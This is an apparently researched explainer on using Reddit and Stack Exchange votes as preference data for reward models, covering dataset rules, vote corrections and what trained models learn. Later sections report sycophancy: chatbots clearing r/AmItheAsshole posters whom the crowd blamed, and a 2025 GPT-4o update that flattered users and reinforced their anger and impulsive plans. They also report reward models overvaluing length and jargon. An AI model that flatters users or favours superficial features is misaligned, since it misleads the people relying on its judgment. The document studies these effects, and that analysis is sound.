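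| Upvotes minus downvotes | New score | New score if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 to 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 to 21 | 4 | 5 |
| 22 to 44 | 5 | 6 |

The rounding removes many pairs with close vote counts, but not all. Answers with 5 and 10 votes tie, so they cannot form a pair, while answers with 10 and 11 votes can. Acceptance is worth about as much as doubling the votes, so one person's decision can outweigh a ten-vote lead. For example, an accepted answer with 11 votes ranks above an unaccepted one with 21.

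Downvoted answers can appear in these pairs only as the rejected answer. All negative totals become −1, so an answer at −1 ties with one at −30.

There were 1.1 million Reddit pairs. Each consisted of two comment chains from the same post that differed only in the last comment, which was sometimes deep in a thread. The researchers labelled the chain whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They removed deleted comments and bots, and used only subreddits that they thought had good data. These ranged from r/askscience and r/AskHistorians to r/Showerthoughts and r/malefashionadvice, so "better" could mean more accurate in one pair and funnier in another.

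The chains also included an alias for each author. If these aliases were the authors' usual Reddit names, a model could learn whose comments tend to get votes and predict votes partly from reputation.

Neither set has a rule about when answers were posted, so an answer from the first five minutes can be preferred over a better one posted the next day. Traits typical of early answers then count as signs of quality.

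Askell and colleagues then split each pair into two separate judgments. If A beat B, the model had to score A higher with the label "good" than with the label "bad", and do the reverse for B. An answer with 500 votes was therefore treated as bad if it was paired with one that had 1,000. They found that this version prepared the model better for later training, perhaps because it had less of the forum's ranking to unlearn.

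They also trained the model to imitate the winning text. They suspected that without this it tended to learn "trivial" features such as length, as one would expect if such features predicted part of the bias.

Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) later used a simpler rule on a larger scale. For *WorldPM*, they built about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, also without a time rule. They counted acceptance as one extra upvote and preferred the answer with the higher total, however small the difference. Acceptance could therefore break a tie between two answers with 20 votes each, but it could not lift an answer with 11 votes above one with 21. Most questions had only one answer, so they yielded no pairs.

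### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), by Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues, uses time to deal with the advantage of early comments. It contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits. According to Stanford's dataset card, the description published with the data, a pair must meet these conditions:

- Both comments reply directly to the same post, and the one with the higher score came later.
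- The post has a score of at least 10 and each comment at least 2, which takes one net upvote from other users.
- The post consists of text instead of a link, dates from before 2023, and has no edits or "over 18" label.
- Neither comment comes from a moderator, a deleted account or the person who wrote the post.

The creators chose large subreddits where people ask questions and value helpful answers. They started from the 1,000 top-scoring posts in each, then used Reddit's search to find similar ones, up to about 7,500 posts per subreddit. Two subreddits about cooking and baking supply a quarter of the pairs, while r/AskHistorians supplies less than 1%. The card describes r/AskHistorians as an exception because its moderators expect answers to cite sources. It also warns that the winner of a pair is not necessarily the more factual comment.

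The larger *SHP-2* has 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites, and it gives the same reason for the time rule. If a later comment outscores an earlier one, its higher score cannot be due to extra time on the page.

*Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* found that early comments collect more votes than their extra time alone explains, so dividing each score by the comment's age would not fully correct for the advantage of being early.

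The card's example comes from r/AskCulinary, where someone wanted to take ten pounds of raspberries apart, down to the individual seeds. One comment suggested Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down plant tissue, and scored 340. Another explained that raspberry stains fade over time, and scored 166. The enzyme comment is the winner because it scored higher even though it was posted two seconds later. The score ratio is 340/166, or 2.05.

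The label is sensible, since only the winner addresses the question. But a two-second head start gives a comment almost no advantage, so the time rule added nothing to the evidence. If the enzyme comment had come two seconds before the other, the rule would have excluded the pair, even though the evidence would have been just as good. The loser also had 166 points, so a comment labeled "not preferred" can still be popular with voters.

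The rule mattered more in an example from Stack Exchange's site for academics. Someone asked how to respond if an author asks whether you reviewed their paper. One answer scored 2, and another, posted 6.4 hours later, scored 5. The later answer won despite the other's head start, but by only three votes.

One line of the SHP card gives the time rule backwards. In the list of selection rules, the preferred comment "was written no later than" the other. The card's introduction and its definition of the field that records the time between the two comments both give the opposite rule. The raspberry example is consistent with the introduction, so the line is almost certainly a mistake. A developer who followed it literally would keep the pairs that the rule should exclude.

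### What the time rule lets through

A small calculation shows how much the direction of the rule matters. Suppose one comment is better than another by 1, the earlier comment has a head start of 1, and luck has a spread of 1. The better comment is equally likely to come first or second. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these results:

| Pairs kept | Share of all pairs | Better comment wins |
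|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 100% | 69% |
| Only those the later comment won | 31% | 81% |
| Only those the earlier comment won | 69% | 64% |

The rule discards more than two thirds of the pairs but makes the rest more reliable. The remaining pairs are even more reliable than votes where neither comment has a head start, in which the better comment would win 73% of the time, probably because a comment that wins despite a handicap had a larger advantage.

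Gao and colleagues at Microsoft had earlier handled timing differently. They paired replies posted within an hour of each other, required a minimum gap in votes, and let either reply win. They used replies with more downvotes than upvotes only as losers. From Reddit data for 2011 and 2012, they built 40.7 million pairs based on votes.

The choice of rule can completely change what a model learns from a thread. Imagine a post with five direct replies:

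| Comment | Time after the post | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 400 |
| B | 20 minutes | 90 |
| C | 2 hours | 150 |
| D | 5 hours | −12 |
| E | 5 hours 30 minutes | 30 |

Five comments make ten possible pairs, and Anthropic's rule for Reddit could produce any of them. The other two rules try to correct for timing, but they have no pair in common. Gao and colleagues' rule allows A over B and E over D, if the gaps in votes are large enough, while SHP's rule allows only C over B.

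Comment A, the most popular of the five, is missing from SHP's version. The first comment in a thread can never win a pair, because there is no earlier comment for it to beat. It appears only if a later comment outscores it, and then only as the loser. If scores fall steadily from the first comment to the last, the thread supplies no pairs. The rule therefore removes many wins that comments would have owed to being posted early, but it also removes the win of a first comment that was the best answer.

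Comment D is missing because of the minimum score. SHP excludes comments that voters pushed below their starting score, so even the losing comment in a pair is one that people liked. This keeps a model trained on SHP from learning directly that unpopular opinions are bad answers, but also from learning what is wrong with abusive or plainly false comments. The card advises against using the data to teach a model to avoid harm.

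SHP-2 is less strict about low scores. It includes downvoted answers from Stack Exchange because its creators thought that low scores there more often meant an answer was wrong than abusive. Its released Reddit data also contain some comments with scores of 0 or below, although its stated minimum for Reddit is 2.

The time rule replaces a predictable bias towards early comments with one towards late comments. Every winner in SHP was posted later than the loser, or at the same moment, so any sign in the text that a comment came late predicts the label. A late commenter might write that the other answers have missed something, or might have spent longer on the comment. A model can pick up these signs without seeing the times. To measure this bias, researchers could train a model to predict from the text alone which of two comments came later, then check how often the comment it picks is SHP's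 winner.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of short stories from r/WritingPrompts, offers weak evidence of this. It uses SHP's time rule, and the longer story won in 65.25% of pairs. People who post later may have spent more time writing. But longer answers also tend to get more votes in Wang and colleagues' Stack Exchange data, which have no time rule, so lateness may explain little of the difference. Fein and colleagues then dropped pairs until winners were shorter as often as they were longer.

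They also tested whether the time rule helped. A model trained without it levelled off at 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for one trained with the rule but without length balancing. This is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because the researchers also used it to build the test. A model trained on pairs chosen in the same way as the test pairs has an advantage, whether or not those pairs reflect quality better. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains reward models with the help of written critiques, still uses LitBench's pairs for both training and evaluation.

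Herding that starts with a chance upvote, like those in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment, can raise a late comment's score as easily as an early one's. A later comment that outscores an earlier one cannot have won by having more time, because the earlier comment was on the page whenever the later one was. But the later comment may have been higher on the page, possibly by luck.

Stanford's card for SHP acknowledges that the label is "not necessarily what we would get if we asked users to independently vote", because high scores attract more upvotes. It also warns that models trained on the data may not work well where people vote without seeing scores. The card credits Greg Stoddard with the point.

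Such luck does more damage when a thread produces many pairs. SHP takes up to 50 comments from a post, which can form as many as 1,225 pairs. If the last of 50 comments has the highest score, it wins 49 of them, so a chance run of upvotes for it looks like 49 separate pieces of evidence.

### How large a lead should count

The SHP card advises developers that training on less data may help. It suggests using only pairs above a certain score ratio, such as 2, because a large lead is a stronger signal. It also suggests limiting the number of pairs from each post.

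As evidence, the creators trained a model on r/AskCulinary pairs with a ratio of at least 2 and no more than five pairs per post. It did better on test pairs with ratios below 3.5, and they saw "no real downsides". But the training data differed in both the ratio and the limit on pairs per post, so the improvement may have come from the limit instead.

A ratio also doesn't reflect how many people voted. Scores of 4 and 2 have a ratio of 2, but they can come from only three upvotes on one comment and one on the other. If readers liked both comments equally, four votes would split at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time. Scores of 1,000 and 600 have a ratio of only 1.67, so the filter drops them, even though such a large gap would almost never arise by chance if the votes were independent. A developer who wants to remove comments that won by chance should therefore also set a minimum number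 of votes. LitBench requires at least 10 upvotes for each story and a gap of at least 25% of the winner's total.

Requiring a larger lead reduces the effect of luck but can increase the effect of predictable bias. Suppose one comment is better than another by 1 point, neither has a head start, and luck has a spread of 1. Keeping only pairs where the winner leads by at least 1 point raises the share of correct labels from 73% to 81%. If the worse comment has 1.5 points of predictable bias in its favor, the same filter lowers the share from 38% to 33%, because large leads now come more often from bias than from quality.

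Wang and colleagues found little benefit from larger vote gaps in Stack Exchange pairs. They sorted the pairs into four groups by the difference in votes, from 1–2 up to 11 or more, trained a model on each group, and tested the models on five sets of comparisons. Accuracy with the largest gaps was higher than with the smallest on RewardBench (85.2% against 79.9%) but lower on RM-Bench (71.1% against 75.2%). Results on the other three sets varied by less than 3 points.

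This doesn't directly contradict the advice for SHP, because that advice is about the ratio of votes and Wang and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference. Answers with 511 and 500 votes fall in their top group, but the ratio is only 1.02. Stack Exchange voters may also be more consistent than Reddit's, which would make a small lead there more informative.

Developers who filter SHP-2 by ratio need to check for scores of zero or below first. When the loser's score is 0, the ratio is undefined, but the released data record 5 against 0 as a ratio of 5,000. A filter for large ratios would keep that pair as one of the strongest in the dataset, even though it rests on about five votes. When the loser's score is negative and the winner's is positive, the ratio is negative, so the same filter would discard a pair with scores of 50 and −25, even though voters disagreed with the loser most clearly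 in such pairs.

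## What models trained on votes learn about human judgment

Researchers have measured how often reward models trained on pairs of forum posts predict votes correctly and, in a few cases, which features the models rely on. There is much less evidence that votes cause particular behaviour in a finished chatbot, such as siding with the user.

### How well a model can predict votes

Stanford researchers trained FLAN-T5-xl, a Google language model with three billion parameters, on all the training pairs in SHP. The model picked the higher-scoring comment in 72–73% of test pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy on individual subreddits ranged from 65% to 80%.

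They also released two models trained on chatbot users' choices as well as SHP. The 780-million-parameter model reached 72.0% accuracy, and the three-billion-parameter model reached 72.8%. Luck in the votes may explain why the larger model gained so little. If the better comment wins only 80% of pairs, even a perfect judge of the text will be right 80% of the time. Nobody can run the same thread twice, so it is hard to tell how close 72% is to the limit.

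Accuracy also doesn't show what a model has learned. Always choosing the longer story would have been right in 65% of LitBench's original pairs, without any judgment of quality.

### Whether forums share one standard of helpfulness

Upvotes don't seem to reflect one general standard. According to Stanford's dataset card, a model will do poorly on subreddits unrelated to its training data, as when one trained on cooking answers has to predict votes on answers about cars. Local standards seem to matter even within a mixed dataset, since *ComPO* (2024) found that giving a reward model the subreddit's name helped it in most subreddits.

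A result from Wang and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of several forums, then tested it on comparisons of chatbot answers. The table gives the percentage it got right.

| Source of the training pairs | Users' choices between chatbot answers | Correct against incorrect answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
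| Stack Exchange's mathematics site only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |

Training on votes on mathematics answers prepared the model for general conversation as well as training on votes from the whole network did. This suggests that some of what a model learns from votes on one subject applies to others.

The two findings are compatible if forums agree about bad answers but differ in how they rank good ones. Both comments in an SHP pair have at least one net upvote, so predicting the winner requires knowing the particular forum's tastes. Many of Wang and colleagues' test pairs contain an answer that is wrong or off-topic, and a model could learn to spot such answers from almost any forum. Their model was also newer and larger than Stanford's, so it may have relied more on its earlier training.

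None of the models trained on forum votes predicted users' own choices well. Neither did ArmoRM, a reward model built for comparing chatbot answers, which scored 60.2%. Stack Exchange's lead over Reddit may come as much from its subjects and writers as from its voters.

### What forum pairs add to other labels

Forum pairs are most useful when a developer has few labels of other kinds. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a mixture of Stack Exchange pairs, Reddit pairs and reverted vandalism from Wikipedia, then on one of seven smaller datasets about summaries, common sense and ethics. With 500 pairs from the smaller dataset, training on the mixture first significantly raised the average accuracy of models above about one billion parameters, but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models gained less.

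Splitting each forum pair into separate "good" and "bad" judgments raised accuracy by 5 percentage points when the second stage had 500 pairs, and by 2 points when it had 5,000.

Another of their experiments raises doubts about how much the votes contributed. The researchers kept the winning comment in each Reddit pair but replaced the loser with text written by a language model. These pairs prepared a model significantly better for the common-sense test and somewhat better for judging summaries, but results on ethics were mixed. Both tests with better results contain machine-written text, which probably gave these pairs an advantage. Still, votes had not ranked the two texts against each other, so some of the benefit of forum data may come from pairing good human writing with something worse.

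Wang and colleagues also found, using a 72-billion-parameter model, that training first on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs helped more when fewer other labels were available. It raised accuracy on a coding test from 60.8% to 69.3% when the model was then trained on about 7,000 labelled pairs, but only from 72.2% to 73.5% when it was then trained on about 800,000.

They also used reward models to train a chatbot. When the reward model's training included the forum stage, the chatbot's score rose from 56.6 to 64.5 on Alibaba's own coding test and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing. This is direct evidence that training a reward model on forum pairs can change how a chatbot behaves. However, the comparison model had no extra training stage, so some of the gain may come from training on the text of millions more answers rather than from the votes.

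### Surface features

A model trained on votes can exaggerate what voters like, such as the longer answers that tend to win on Stack Exchange. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' model picked the winner in 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. Its choices were more closely tied to length than the votes were. The same was true of formatting, such as lists and bold type, though the link was weaker than for length.

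Larger models and models trained on more data exaggerated the link between length and votes less, as they gradually learned the pairs in which the shorter answer got more votes. When the researchers used the model to choose the best of 256 chatbot answers, later versions chose shorter ones. So a small model trained on a few thousand forum pairs will probably overvalue length more than a large one trained on millions.

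In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied exaggeration in reward models trained on other data. They rewrote answers to add one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people then judged each pair. The models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of cases. On average, the added features correlated positively with the models' choices (+0.36) but slightly negatively with people's (−0.12).

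The training data partly explain the models' preference for lists. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people picked the answer with a list in 65.5% of cases where only one answer had one. In the test, the models picked the answer with a list 89.5% of the time. People in the test also liked lists, so much of the models' preference was not an error. The models disagreed with people most about jargon and vagueness.

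These four reward models learned from Skywork, a preference dataset that is not based on forum votes. Wang and colleagues' results with forum votes cover only length and formatting. A model would probably also exaggerate other things that forum voters like, such as a confident tone, but that is an inference.

### Values that come from the base model

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model and inherits some of its preferences from that model. Two reward models by the same developer, trained on the same preference data, favored different answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom".

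Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found the same pattern across ten reward models and 54 versions of such questions. Reward models built on Llama favoured words about achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way before preference training.

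The researchers then trained their own reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. The gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed during training, but it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to offset most of it, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. The data came from Skywork and another collection, Unified Feedback, so this experiment did not test forum votes either.

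If forum pairs work similarly, training on a small set of them will leave many of the base model's values unchanged. SHP has only 3,541 pairs from r/AskHistorians, so a reward model trained on those alone might get its values more from its base model than from the subreddit's voters. Votes could also affect the base model, because developers use them to select pretraining text. However, Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the pretrained models, but not to particular text in their training data.

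### Moral verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole

On the subreddit r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply with a verdict and a reason, and vote on one another's replies. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists five labels: "you're the asshole" (the poster is at fault), "not the asshole" (the other party is), "everyone sucks here" (both are), "no assholes here" (neither is), and a request for more information.

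Researchers have used these verdicts to train models. In 2020, Ai2 released Scruples, which pairs about 32,000 of the subreddit's stories with some 625,000 judgments taken from readers' comments. It counts the verdicts on each story, so it shows how divided the readers were. Ai2's 2021 model Delphi, which judges short descriptions of actions, was trained partly on Scruples. But most of its training labels came from paid workers, so its behaviour is weak evidence about what models learn from votes.

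Recent studies use the subreddit mainly to measure sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The best known, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025), tested eight models on the ELEPHANT benchmark. It used 2,000 posts whose writers the subreddit had found at fault and 2,000 whose writers it had cleared. On average, the models cleared the writer in 42% of the cases where the subreddit had found fault.

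### What the verdict measures

In that study, the verdict is the label in the top comment, which may not be the most common label. If 60 commenters clear the poster and split the upvotes, but one early, funny comment condemning the poster scores highest, the verdict is "You're the asshole". Herding and page position can therefore change a moral verdict, as they can change any other ranking.

The voters are strangers who have read only one side of the story. According to Stanford's card, Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, though the readers of one subreddit may differ. Cheng and colleagues call the verdicts an imperfect proxy. They also mention complaints that the subreddit clears people disproportionately often and, conversely, that its users are too harsh.

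*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) uses posts with at least 50 judgments, which gives a better idea of how divided readers were. It merges four of the labels into two, counting "everyone sucks here" as blame and "no assholes here" as no blame. This makes the verdicts easier to compare with a model's yes-or-no answer, but it hides whether readers also blamed the other person.

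### How lenient the models are

The 42% figure covers only people the crowd condemned, but models also condemned people the crowd had cleared. The table uses the ELEPHANT results for one-word verdicts. Its last column shows the share of posters the crowd would have to clear for the model to clear the same share overall. That share is a / (a + b), where a is the first percentage and b is the second.

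| Model | Cleared when the crowd condemned | Condemned when the crowd cleared | Crowd clearance rate for equal leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 21% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45% | 15% | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% | 28% |
| Average of eight models | 44% | 25% | 64% |

Suppose the crowd clears 75% of ordinary posters and the models make errors at the same rates on ordinary posts. GPT-4o would then clear about 84% of posters, while the average model would clear 67%, fewer than the crowd. GPT-4o looks lenient under almost any assumption. For several other models, much of the disagreement could be ordinary error in both directions.

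Reducing one kind of error can easily increase the other. When the researchers asked Llama 4 Scout for direct advice, "even if critical", it cleared only 8% of the people the crowd had condemned, down from 34%, but condemned 77% of those the crowd had cleared, up from 38%. None of the six methods they tried, including further training on the subreddit's verdicts, beat the unmodified Gemini on a measure that balances missed condemnations against false ones.

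When the crowd had judged a poster guilty, the models were more likely to agree if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to clear the poster if it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. Cheng and colleagues report that this exaggerates a trend already present in the crowd's verdicts. The models could have learned it from Reddit or from the many other texts about couples.

A follow-up, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), tested eleven models on 2,000 posts whose top comment blamed the poster. The models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate used for comparison was 0% because the posts were selected that way. If a fifth of commenters usually disagreed with the top comment, a commenter picked at random would have cleared 20% of posters. The models' rate would still be high, but the gap would be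 31 percentage points instead of 51.

### Tests that rely less on the crowd

A model that tells both sides of a quarrel that they did nothing wrong is probably flattering at least one of them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four newer models for this. They used 1,000 conflicts in which the subreddit had cleared the poster, each paired with a second version told by the other person. The models had to answer "You're the asshole" or "not the asshole" to each version. DeepSeek, when accessed through its programming interface, cleared both sides in 82.3% of the conflicts.

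This test assumes that the two sides cannot both be in the right, even if the crowd picked the wrong one. That assumption may not hold for some conflicts. If a model blames neither person, it must answer "not the asshole" twice, which the test counts as flattery. The second version can also add excuses. In one example, a teenager complains about a mother who went out drinking without making dinner, while the mother's version describes a "much-needed night" with coworkers. A fair reader could excuse each of them based on the facts they gave.

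The results also depended on how people accessed the model. DeepSeek cleared both sides in only 43.0% of conflicts on its consumer website. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on its website than through its programming interface. Klem and Peters could not identify the cause, but hidden instructions and other product settings can differ between the two. If those settings can change the rate this much, researchers cannot tell from a chatbot's answers alone whether its flattery comes from its training data.

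*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares how seven models evaluated a story about an unspecified person with how they responded to the same story presented as something the user was sharing. In the second case, the models withheld between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama) of the criticisms they had made of the stranger. This is stronger evidence of favouring the user because the standard is each model's own judgment rather than the crowd's verdict. But the two requests differed in more than the person involved. The first asked for an evaluation, while the second resembled a conversation, in which people also often keep criticism to themselves.

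### When the user is the only voter

Developers also collect approval from chatbot users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also reinforced users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

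The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's explanation that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to memory, may have combined to cause the model's sycophancy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It did not publish a measurement of how much the ratings contributed, so its account of their role is an informed judgment rather than an experimental result.

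Unlike an upvote, a thumbs-up comes from the person the answer praises or criticises, and no other reader can outvote them. Raters also see no score to follow, so herding cannot explain the result. The episode is evidence about the risks of individual approval, but it is little evidence about forum votes.

The follow-up study by Cheng and colleagues compares the two kinds of approval more directly. In one experiment, 804 people imagined they had written one of four r/AmItheAsshole posts, each with a top comment that blamed the author. Half read an AI reply that cleared them, and half read one that agreed with the subreddit. Those who read the flattering reply rated its quality 9% higher than the other group rated theirs, although Reddit's voters had preferred the opposite verdict.

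A second experiment with 800 people discussing conflicts from their own lives also found a 9% difference. Participants who talked to the flattering chatbot rated their own behaviour 1.04 points more justified on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the other chatbot, and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends. The researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so some of the difference may reflect people's dislike of unfair criticism. Neither experiment included a neutral chatbot for comparison.

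### Agreement with the crowd and agreement with the user

Agreeing with the people who vote on an answer is different from agreeing with the person who asked the question. People often overlook this difference when they argue that models trained on votes learn to agree with their users because votes reward agreement.

Training against a reward model multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. In the simplest case:

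new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(βd)

Here d is the reward for an answer that agrees with the user minus the reward for one that doesn't, and β is the strength of the training. Training makes a model more agreeable if d is positive and less agreeable if d is negative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a more general version of this condition by Shapira and colleagues. They also cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people comparing chatbot answers tend to prefer those that match the user's views. That preference makes d positive on average in such comparisons, which are a different kind of data from forum votes.

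Suppose 80% of users share a community's opinion, a model agrees with each user half the time before training, and βd is either 1 or −1. The table shows how often the model agrees after training.

| What the reward model favours | Users who share the community's opinion | Users who don't | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the community | 73% | 27% | 64% |
| Agreement with the user | 73% | 73% | 73% |

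Agreement rises overall in both cases, even though the first reward model has no preference for flattery. The difference is visible only with users who disagree with the community. Posters whom r/AmItheAsshole voters judged to be in the wrong are such users, since they usually hoped for the opposite verdict. A model that had learned the subreddit's votes faithfully would also judge them to be in the wrong. Chatbots clear half of them, so the votes are unlikely to be a direct cause of this leniency.

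Voters on some forums favor comments that disagree with the person asking. About 11% of SHP's pairs come from r/changemyview, where the preferred comment is usually the more popular of two arguments against the poster's view.

Votes could still indirectly teach a model to flatter users. People often post in communities that share their views, so the answer that pleases the voters often pleases the poster too. A reward model that is given the post but not the subreddit's name may learn to infer the poster's opinions from the wording and favour answers that match. It would then favour agreeing with both a gun owner and a supporter of gun control, in the terms each one's own subreddit would upvote. This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from how people choose forums rather than from measurements of a trained model.

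## Ways to correct votes or collect better ones

Developers can adjust votes already cast or use them differently in training. Forums can change what readers see before they vote and what they are asked to judge. Each remedy reduces some distortions but not others, and none can restore comments that moderators removed or supply comments that nobody wrote.

### Estimating votes under equal conditions

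Herding and position bias both depend on what a voter saw. One way to correct for them is to estimate how people would have voted if every answer had had the same rank and the same earlier votes. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, by Chang Liu, Yixin Wang and Moontae Lee, does this for Stack Exchange. The method gives each vote on an answer this chance of being an upvote:

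P(upvote) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D)

Here q is the answer's quality, R is the share of its earlier votes that were upvotes, L is its length relative to the other answers, and D is its rank on the page, with 1 at the top. The method estimates q and the weights λ, ν and β from the voting record. A large λ means strong herding, and a large β means voters are more likely to upvote answers near the top. The method then averages each answer's predicted chance of an upvote over the ranks and earlier votes found across the community.

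Suppose λ is 1, β is 2 and length makes no difference. Answers A and B both get upvotes from 80% of their voters. A is at the top of the page with an earlier share of 90%, and B is in fourth place with an earlier share of 50%. Rank and earlier votes add 1.9 to x for A but only 0.9 for B, so A's quality must be −0.51 and B's 0.49. If both had been in second place with an earlier share of 70%, the model would predict upvotes from 70% of A's voters and 86% of B's.

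Liu and colleagues illustrate the correction for position with two answers that get three upvotes each, one always in first place and the other always in second. The second-placed answer gets the higher quality estimate (0.486 against 0.466) because its upvotes were harder to get. For herding, they compare an answer that gets three upvotes and then three downvotes with one whose votes alternate. Both have a score of 0, but the first gets the lower estimate (−0.146 against −0.118) because its downvotes went against a favourable majority.

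They also argue that a downvote should count for more lower down the page. A version of their example in which each answer has three downvotes seems to confirm this, but the fitted β is almost certainly negative when every vote is a downvote. If a community's β is positive, the same formula makes a downvote at the top more surprising, so it would hurt the top answer more.

The researchers tested the method on the 120 largest Stack Exchange communities, using votes up to October 2022. Because the true quality of the answers is unknown, they estimated it from how positive the comments under an answer were and, separately, from how helpful OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answer. They compared their ranking with the ranking by score and with one from an earlier method, the Chinese Voting Process, which corrects for herding but not position. The new ranking correlated better with GPT-4o's ratings than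 the ranking by score did in 80.8% of communities, and better than both other rankings in 75%. The results were almost the same when quality was estimated from comments.

The adjustment raised the share of answer pairs ranked in the same order as GPT-4o ranked them from about 54% to 63% on the politics site, but only from about 57% to 58% on the philosophy site. Weights learned on one forum may not suit another, because the biases also varied. Mathematics communities tended to follow the majority but were less sensitive to rank, while politics and philosophy communities showed the opposite pattern.

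The two substitutes for quality, comment tone and answer helpfulness, are less independent than they seem. GPT-4o rated both in a single prompt containing the question, the answer and four comments, and was told to judge helpfulness "considering all the COMMENTS". Popular answers have more readers and so may attract more objections, which would lower both ratings and make the plain score look worse than it is. A stronger test would have experts judge the answers without seeing comments, votes or rank.

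### Hidden causes of both rank and votes

The correction also assumes that, after adjusting for length, nothing that affects an answer's earlier votes and rank also affects the next person's vote. Quality is an exception, since it affects both. The fitted q should absorb much of quality's effect, but only if the model can separate quality from herding. The data cannot confirm the assumption, and Liu and colleagues list it among their study's limitations.

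Other hidden causes would bias the model in different ways. Dev and colleagues found that authors' badges attract votes. Badges change little while people vote on an answer, so the model would attribute their effect to the answer's quality. A link from a friendly site might bring a burst of upvotes in one afternoon, which the model could wrongly attribute to herding.

*The myopia of crowds*, a study of 250 Stack Exchange communities over five years, found that the more answers a question had, the more voters relied on shortcuts such as page order and how much of the page's text an answer took up. They were also more likely to vote for an answer once the asker had accepted it. Liu and colleagues adjust for order and length, and they drop votes that an answer received after it was accepted. Askers relied on such shortcuts even more than voters did, which is a reason to doubt labelling rules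 that give acceptance extra weight, as Anthropic's did.

Like the score itself, the method leaves out people who read an answer without voting. It also needs the order of the votes, but Stack Exchange's public records give only the day of each vote. The missing times matter most in the first hours, when herding has the greatest effect.

Liu and colleagues used their estimates to rerank answers, not to train a language model. A developer could build preference pairs from the estimates instead of the raw scores, but the study does not show whether a reward model would learn more from those pairs.

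### Vote counts as strength of preference

Most training methods ignore how far one comment outscores another. In an example from Stanford's SHP dataset, someone asked whether other people cut the sugar in recipes, and four comments scored 101, 15, 14 and 9. Ordinary training treats it as equally certain that the comment with 15 points is better than the one with 14 and that the one with 101 is better than the one with 9.

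Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replace that certainty with a target based on the two scores, v₁ and v₂:

target = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The constant c, set to 1, pulls the target towards 0.5 when there are few votes. The target is 0.91 for scores of 101 and 9, 0.60 for 14 and 9, and 0.52 for 15 and 14. A model trained on these targets learns a large difference in reward for the first pair and almost none for the last.

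They combined the targets with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with the answers the same model gave before preference training.

| Model and method, trained on SHP | Wins on Reddit prompts | Wins on general prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, ordinary DPO | 42.1% | 32.7% |
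| LLaMA 7B, every label 30% uncertain | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| LLaMA 7B, targets from votes | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, ordinary DPO | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B, every label 30% uncertain | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, targets from votes | 53.4% | 57.1% |

The gain for LLaMA looks large because ordinary DPO made that model worse. Treating every label as 30% uncertain, without using the votes, produced about two thirds of the gain on Reddit prompts and 85% on general ones. With Pythia, the same fixed uncertainty lowered the results, and the gain from using votes over ordinary DPO was within the margin of error. The vote counts may therefore help mainly by setting a sensible level of uncertainty.

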